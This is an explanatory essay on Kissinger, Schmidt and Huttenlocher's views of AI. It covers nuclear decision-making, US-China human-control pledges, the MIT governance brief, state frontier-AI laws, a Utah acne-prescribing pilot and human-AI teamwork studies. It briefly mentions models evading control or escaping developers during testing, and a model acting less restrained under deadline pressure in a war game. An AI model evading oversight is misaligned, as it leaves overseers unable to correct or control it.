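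3. The leading cyber and AI powers should define their doctrines and limits, and look for points where these match their rivals'. This has gone best. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The discussion in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, with a former White House arms control official, treats this as only a starting point, since AI is beginning to enter early-warning systems. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution urging human control over nuclear weapons, but the United States and Russia voted against it. In November 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi went further than the 2024 statement, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he describes an agreement that neither side will launch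 a major military operation without a human being involved. As Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported, neither government has explained how this will work.

4. Nuclear states should review their command and warning systems, and find ways to rule out cyberattacks on them. Congress ordered an independent review of American systems in December 2021, weeks after the book came out. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, was still urging the government to consider AI in its reviews of the arsenal more than three years later. One country's review also does nothing about its rival's false alarms.

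5. The major technological powers should agree on ways to gain decision time in a crisis. They haven't. The Trump–Xi understanding requires a person to be involved, but that person might have five minutes. American and Chinese experts warned of exactly this in AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). Their proposals, which The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* lists, include a hotline, a ban on AI interference with nuclear systems and human control of serious cyberattacks. Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* goes to the root of the problem by asking states to give up plans that call for prompt nuclear retaliation.

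6. The major AI powers should consider how to limit the spread of military AI, possibly through a nonproliferation effort backed by diplomacy and the threat of force. The nearest thing is American control of chip exports, which the Commerce Department tightened again in November 2026. But those controls target China, which is itself a major AI power. Cold War nonproliferation, in Allison's account, rested on the two superpowers' shared wish to keep the bomb from everyone else. Washington and Beijing have no such joint policy on AI.

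Reviewers disagreed about how useful this advice was. Project Syndicate introduced Nye's review by saying that the risks of AI are best addressed sooner rather than later. Glenn (2023), in *Book Review*, for the US Army War College, called the book a short, effective primer. He thought it offered little new to readers who knew AI well, but that its implications for national security deserved attention.

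John Sutherlin was much harsher in Joint Force Quarterly, a US military journal. He found the book vague and thinly researched, and when the co-authors wrote that governments, universities and companies should aim to establish limits, he asked "How?" The mistake about halicin supports his criticism of the research. He is also right that the advice is vague, since the co-authors ask for more decision time without saying how many minutes would be enough or how anyone would verify a promise to wait. But the 2024 statement is just as vague, and rivals this suspicious of each other would probably have rejected anything more detailed.

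### War, authority and dignity in *Genesis*

The security chapter of *The Age of AI* (2021) is mainly about states that use AI against one another. *Genesis*, the 2024 sequel, also considers AI as a power in its own right. Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie wrote the sequel without Huttenlocher, so its arguments are theirs.

In a related essay for Foreign Affairs, *War and Peace in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie (2024) argue that international order has lasted partly because its members were roughly equal. They must mean the great powers, since smaller states such as Belgium were never equal to Germany. They expect a far less predictable situation to replace this balance if one state adopts advanced AI well before the others or if AI begins to act independently. This is a bigger worry than the one in *The Age of AI* (2021), because deterrence can survive some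 uncertainty about a rival's weapons, but not a rival strong enough to prevent retaliation.

Their argument about political authority starts with a warning, according to American Diplomacy's *Artificial Intelligence, Hope, and the Human Spirit* (2025), that large technology firms, mostly American and Chinese, often have more influence than individual governments. They also fear that people who can't follow an AI's reasoning will slip back into "a premodern acceptance of unexplained authority", a phrase that Publishers Weekly quotes in its review. This extends the 2021 worry about knowledge without understanding to government, where it is arguably more serious because voters can dismiss a minister more easily than a system that every minister consults.

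The three co-authors begin their discussion of human dignity with Kant, who held that a person is an autonomous being capable of moral reasoning and that others must not treat a person merely as a means. In a passage reposted as *Defining Humanity* (2025), they ask whether AI could meet that standard. Their definition ties dignity to being vulnerable and mortal, so AI probably lacks it. AI is not born, does not die and feels no fear, so they would treat AIs "like literary characters". *Book review*, a LessWrong review, calls this passage confused, with some reason. Kant based dignity on reason and meant his moral law to hold for any rational being, mortal or not. The co-authors exclude AI by requiring vulnerability and mortality, which Kant did not.

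They also ask whether people should adapt to AI or make AI adapt to people. The Washington Times (2024) emphasized their suggestion that people might have to consider re-engineering themselves biologically to avoid becoming inferior to machines. But in the reposted passage they call "premature coevolution" reckless and want machines to learn an adequate idea of humanity first. They have some hope for devices that connect brains to computers, though the LessWrong reviewer argues that they must be overestimating the devices or underestimating how fast AI is advancing. The second seems likely, because surgeons need years to test an implant, while AI companies release new models every few months.

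## His proposals for regulating AI and working with it

In their 2021 essay for The Wall Street Journal, Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher asked the United States to set up a government-run AI commission staffed by thinkers from many fields. In *AI and the Future*, the last chapter of *The Age of AI*, they gave it two jobs, neither of which involved writing or enforcing rules. It would keep the country intellectually and strategically competitive and make people aware of AI's cultural effects.

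The three also wrote in that chapter that existing principles would frequently "not apply" to AI. Courts consider what a defendant caused and intended, but an AI has no intentions, so the three were unsure whether its maker should be held responsible for what it does. Two years later, *A Framework for U.S. AI Governance* (Huttenlocher, Ozdaglar and Goldston, 2023) started from nearly the opposite presumption, that existing law should apply to AI wherever possible. It treats AI's lack of intentions as a problem with certain statutes.

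Huttenlocher's joint work with Kissinger and Schmidt had already moved in this direction. According to MIT News, their essay on generative AI asked for rules that vary with the technology and the context. MIT News also quotes him as saying at the Aspen Ideas Festival that weighing risk against reward "tends to be domain specific". "The Age of AI" had suggested letting only approved organizations operate artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can learn as broad a range of tasks as a person can, but the MIT brief does not include such a licensing requirement.

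### Existing rules first

Huttenlocher and his MIT colleagues want the same laws and regulators to govern an activity whether a person or AI does it. For example, the Food and Drug Administration would continue to oversee AI that helps with diagnosis. Governments would also have to follow the rule, for instance when they use AI in policing or setting bail.

Huttenlocher defends this rule in MIT EECS's *MIT group releases white papers on governance of AI* by arguing that society has already decided over time which activities are high-risk. Regulators can therefore cover most of the dangerous uses without drawing up a new list like the one the European Union was working on at the time. The rule also stops companies from using AI to get around a law.

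Providers would have to declare a system's intended purposes before deployment, because a regulator can't apply the right law without knowing what the system is for. The brief defines AI very broadly, as "any technology for making decisions or recommendations, or for generating content", which taken literally includes a thermostat. This breadth does little harm where legal duties depend on the activity, but thermostat makers would need an exemption from filing declarations.

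Auditors would check whether systems work as claimed. Providers can rig an audit to hide problems and critics can rig one to invent them, so the MIT group wants public standards for what an audit must look for and what data it must use. The standards could come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology or from a nonprofit like the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies.

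A new federal agency would handle only what existing regulators and audits can't. It might leave much of the detailed work to a self-regulatory organization, an industry body that writes and enforces rules under government charter and oversight. The model is FINRA, which does this for American brokers. Huttenlocher insisted that the government would not be "handing over the keys to the store". But FINRA oversees some 3,000 firms, so no single one dominates it, whereas only a handful of companies train the leading AI models. Amazon, where Huttenlocher is a director, would be an obvious candidate for membership.

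### A hiring tool that discriminates

The brief uses hiring to illustrate an "AI stack," in which one AI system runs on top of another. Suppose a software company rents a general-purpose model from an AI developer and builds a tool on it that ranks job applicants. A hospital buys the tool to shortlist laboratory technicians. The resulting shortlist includes 30 of every 100 men and 18 of every 100 equally qualified women. The women's rate is 60% of the men's, well below the four-fifths threshold that federal agencies adopted in 1978 as a rule of thumb for spotting discrimination.

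Employment law already covers this, and the hospital can't escape it by blaming the software. An applicant can claim either that the employer meant to discriminate or that a practice shuts out one group without good reason, regardless of intent. Since nobody here intended to discriminate, the women need the second claim. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give cases of the second kind low priority. A rejected applicant can still sue, but first she has to find out about the 30 and the 18. The protection people get from extending existing law to AI is therefore limited by regulators' willingness to enforce it.

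Under the brief, the hospital and the software company are primarily responsible, because they use and provide the finished service. The developer of the underlying model may share responsibility if the model did not perform as promised. For example, if the developer guaranteed in the contract that the model would rank CVs without regard to sex, the software company could shift part of the responsibility to it. The MIT group therefore urges companies to ask for enforceable guarantees. It concedes that this works only if buyers can make effective demands, and a small company has little leverage over a developer with a billion users.

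Now suppose the tool shortlists fairly, but the hospital uses it to decide which existing staff to dismiss. The MIT group calls this kind of misuse a "fork in the toaster". We can blame a person for putting a fork in a toaster because everyone knows about toasters and electricity. Likewise, the hospital is responsible for the dismissals only if the software company explained the proper uses and built in good guardrails, and if the limits of such tools are common knowledge.

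In most cases, an AI provider would be responsible for a misuse unless it could show that the user should have known the use was irresponsible, and that the provider could not have foreseen or prevented it. Read strictly, this test would make a toaster manufacturer liable when someone puts a fork in a toaster, because manufacturers foresee that misuse and print warnings about it. The MIT group presumably means to excuse a provider that foresaw a misuse, warned against it and did what it reasonably could, but a court would need that exception written into the rule.

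An audit before or after the sale might have caught the original problem, though neither is easy. Before the sale, the software company could test the tool on sample applicants, but the hospital's real applicants may differ from them. After the sale, an auditor could test it on the real applicants, but would need access to the hospital's confidential records. The auditor should also test the tool and the model together, because the parts of a stack can interact in unexpected ways.

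The rejected women would also like to know why. Huttenlocher and his MIT colleagues use "explainability" to mean an automated account of how a system reached its result that is both accurate and understandable to people. They think this is not currently possible and may never be. They have more hope for interpretability, which only shows what factors or data influenced the result but could still help a great deal here. If the tool marks applicants down for gaps in employment, and more women have gaps because they took time off to raise children, an auditor could find this likely cause without understanding the whole network. To encourage interpretability, regulators could put more requirements on systems that are harder to interpret, or courts could impose heavier liability for them.

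### Dangers that belong to no sector

A general-purpose model fits the scheme badly because its provider can't list everything people will do with it, so the MIT group adds duties for providers. The government could make them disclose whether they intend certain uses, such as medical advice, and require guardrails against uses they don't intend. Warnings would have to appear where users are likely to read them. Providers might also have to monitor their models after release, as drug companies monitor medicines, and pilot new models before releasing them widely.

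Courts could impose heavier liability for harm that a provider could reasonably have foreseen but neither prevented nor adequately warned about. This might apply to the model's developer in the hiring case, even if the developer had promised nothing, because screening CVs is a very foreseeable use.

The main objection to this approach is that rules tied to uses miss dangers that arise before a model is put to use or that cut across sectors. A developer might lose control of a model during internal testing, before the model has any declared purpose. A released model might help someone make a biological weapon, and the regulators of hiring, banking and medicine would all have reason to think that preventing this was another agency's responsibility.

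The brief partly addresses this. Its narrow agency would handle problems outside existing domains, and it recommends stricter rules where AI can do what people can't, such as surveillance on a huge scale. Ozdaglar told MIT EECS that providers of underlying models "should not be completely left out of consideration". A companion brief on large language models, which Brown summarizes in *MIT experts recommend policies for safe, effective use of AI*, recommends that regulators consider how general and how widely available a model is. But nearly all of the duties in the main brief begin when a provider offers a system to users, and it says little about models that are never released.

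State legislators have since focused on developers instead. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and most of its duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. The bill's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. Large developers must publish how they handle such risks and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent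 danger.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same revenue threshold but shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, The Paypers reported in "New York RAISE Act" (November 2026). The act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, both take effect on January 1, 2027. In "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" (July 2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster called SB 315 the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

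These laws fill the gap in the brief but don't replace the brief itself. The hospital's hiring tool could reject thousands of women and still fall far short of California's definition of a catastrophe. Like the brief, SB 53 holds companies to their own statements. Developers must disclose a model's intended uses, and large developers must follow the safety framework they publish, though they choose its risk thresholds themselves.

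### Acne prescriptions in Utah

A pilot in Utah is testing oversight within an existing domain. On October 5, 2026, the state began letting an AI from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, Becker's Hospital Review reported in "Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions" (October 2026). The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, then reviews prescriptions after they are issued through the 500th patient. After that, physicians check a weekly sample.

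Utah's approach is close to what the MIT group wanted. It is a pilot with one narrow purpose, overseen by a regulator that already governs the activity. But applying "the same standards as humans" would not have produced it. Doctors need a licence to prescribe, an AI can't hold one, and MIT's own account of the brief gives an AI prescribing under the guise of a doctor as an example of breaking the law. Utah had to make an exception for the AI and then create safeguards that don't apply to human doctors.

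The safeguards suit acne better than they would suit heart disease. If a type of mistake affects one patient in 200, there is about a 92% chance (1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰) that it occurs at least once among the first 500, so the reviewers have a good chance of seeing it. If it affects one in 5,000, the chance is about 10%. Utah can probably accept discovering such a rare mistake later when the treatment is a skin cream.

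### Getting people and AI to work together

At EmTech AI in April 2026, Huttenlocher talked less about law than about how people should work with AI. He built on the book's idea that AI is a different form of intelligence. He said AI can be very good at appearing to follow moral judgment, but the difference between appearance and reality becomes extremely important in an emergency. People think about how a decision will affect themselves, their families and their colleagues, while AI has no such stakes.

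Huttenlocher expects this always to be true, because he thinks it follows from how machine-learning systems are trained. He gave little argument for that, and one could reply that good behaviour matters more than its source. Still, GPT-5.2 was far more restrained in Payne's war game without a deadline than with one, which is the kind of gap that worries Huttenlocher.

Huttenlocher also thinks researchers should measure how well people and AI work together. Most benchmarks still score an AI working alone, which he thinks is the wrong measure. He would have researchers score a person alone, an AI alone and the two together, though he admits this is much harder. The Turing test made imitating people a goal for researchers, but he prefers the tradition of J. C. R. Licklider, who was at MIT in the 1960s and wanted people and computers to work as partners.

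For the partnership to work, he said, AI must be "legible", meaning that a person can follow what it is doing well enough to work with it. For example, he said, a programmer usually finds a subtle bug by imagining what the colleague who wrote the code was thinking. AI-written code has no such mindset behind it, so some senior engineers tell him to throw the code out and have a person write it. Legibility requires less than a full explanation, and its purpose differs from that of most interpretability work, which he thinks has concentrated on matters such as bias.

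Huttenlocher argued that people and AI have different strengths, so "at least in principle" combining them should give better results. Whether it does depends on how well the person settles disagreements with the AI. Suppose an AI answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly and a person 70%, and their mistakes are independent. Both are right 56% of the time, both are wrong 6% of the time, and they disagree on the other 38%. Always picking the right side in those disagreements would bring the team to 94%, but tossing a coin would bring it to only 75%, worse than the AI alone. To beat the AI, the person has to pick the right side in more than 63% of the disagreements.

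Experiments suggest that people and AI working together often do worse than the better of the two alone. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled over 100 experiments, mostly on older kinds of AI. Teams scored 0.23 below the better of the person or the AI alone, measured in Hedges' g (the difference between two average scores divided by their typical spread, corrected for small samples). *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) breaks this result down into +0.46 when the person was the stronger partner and −0.54 when the AI was. In an example from *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), the team was right 69% of the time, compared with 55% for the person alone and 73% for the AI alone.

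The pattern also holds for newer AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and read the studies, and covered 420 papers on generative AI. Teams of people and AI beat people working alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. The estimate of the shortfall is based on only 54 experiments because most researchers never tested the AI alone, which supports Huttenlocher's complaint about measurement. Without the outliers, the shortfall shrinks to 0.20.

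Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results when people and AI divided the work. This fits Huttenlocher's advice to learn what each does best, though the comparison can't show that dividing the work caused the better results. Explanations from the AI were associated with larger gains over people alone, but the researchers report no such link for gains over whichever of the two did better alone. Explanations may simply persuade people to defer to the AI more often. On present evidence, Huttenlocher is right that combining people and AI is a hard problem worth studying, and adding a person usually doesn't improve the result.

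### Six engineers for fifty

According to MIT's transcript, Huttenlocher said that six good software engineers can now do in a few weeks what might once have taken a team of 50 people six months or a year. If "a few weeks" means three, the work now takes 18 engineer-weeks instead of at least 1,300, which is about a 70-fold gain in productivity.

The best data on ordinary developers show nothing close to it. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of AI tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unsupervised.

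| Measure | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The gains shrink because people still have to review, test and release what the AI writes. Demirer and colleagues estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other, at 0.25. That is low. For a single stage of the work, with code X and human effort H given equal weight for simplicity, it means:

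output = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If X and H both start at 1, output is 1. Doubling the code raises output to about 1.21. Unlimited code raises it only to about 1.26, unless people also do more.

The study doesn't refute Huttenlocher. He was describing excellent engineers with supportive managers, while Demirer and colleagues measured averages and did not cover companies' internal software. Releases may also contain more now than they did before. Huttenlocher also has a good point about meetings, since fifty people form 1,225 pairs who might need to coordinate and six people form 15. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity* that Demirer also recommends smaller teams. But Huttenlocher named no project that achieved the gain, so his six-for-fifty claim is best treated as a story about the best teams.

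If it did become normal, companies would need to find about seventy times as much work for their engineers or employ far fewer of them. Huttenlocher sees a "golden age" for people who can design large systems and worse careers for those who trained mainly to write code. The app stores give little reason to expect enough demand to keep all the engineers employed. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in most of the four marketplaces they studied, but no increase in app use.
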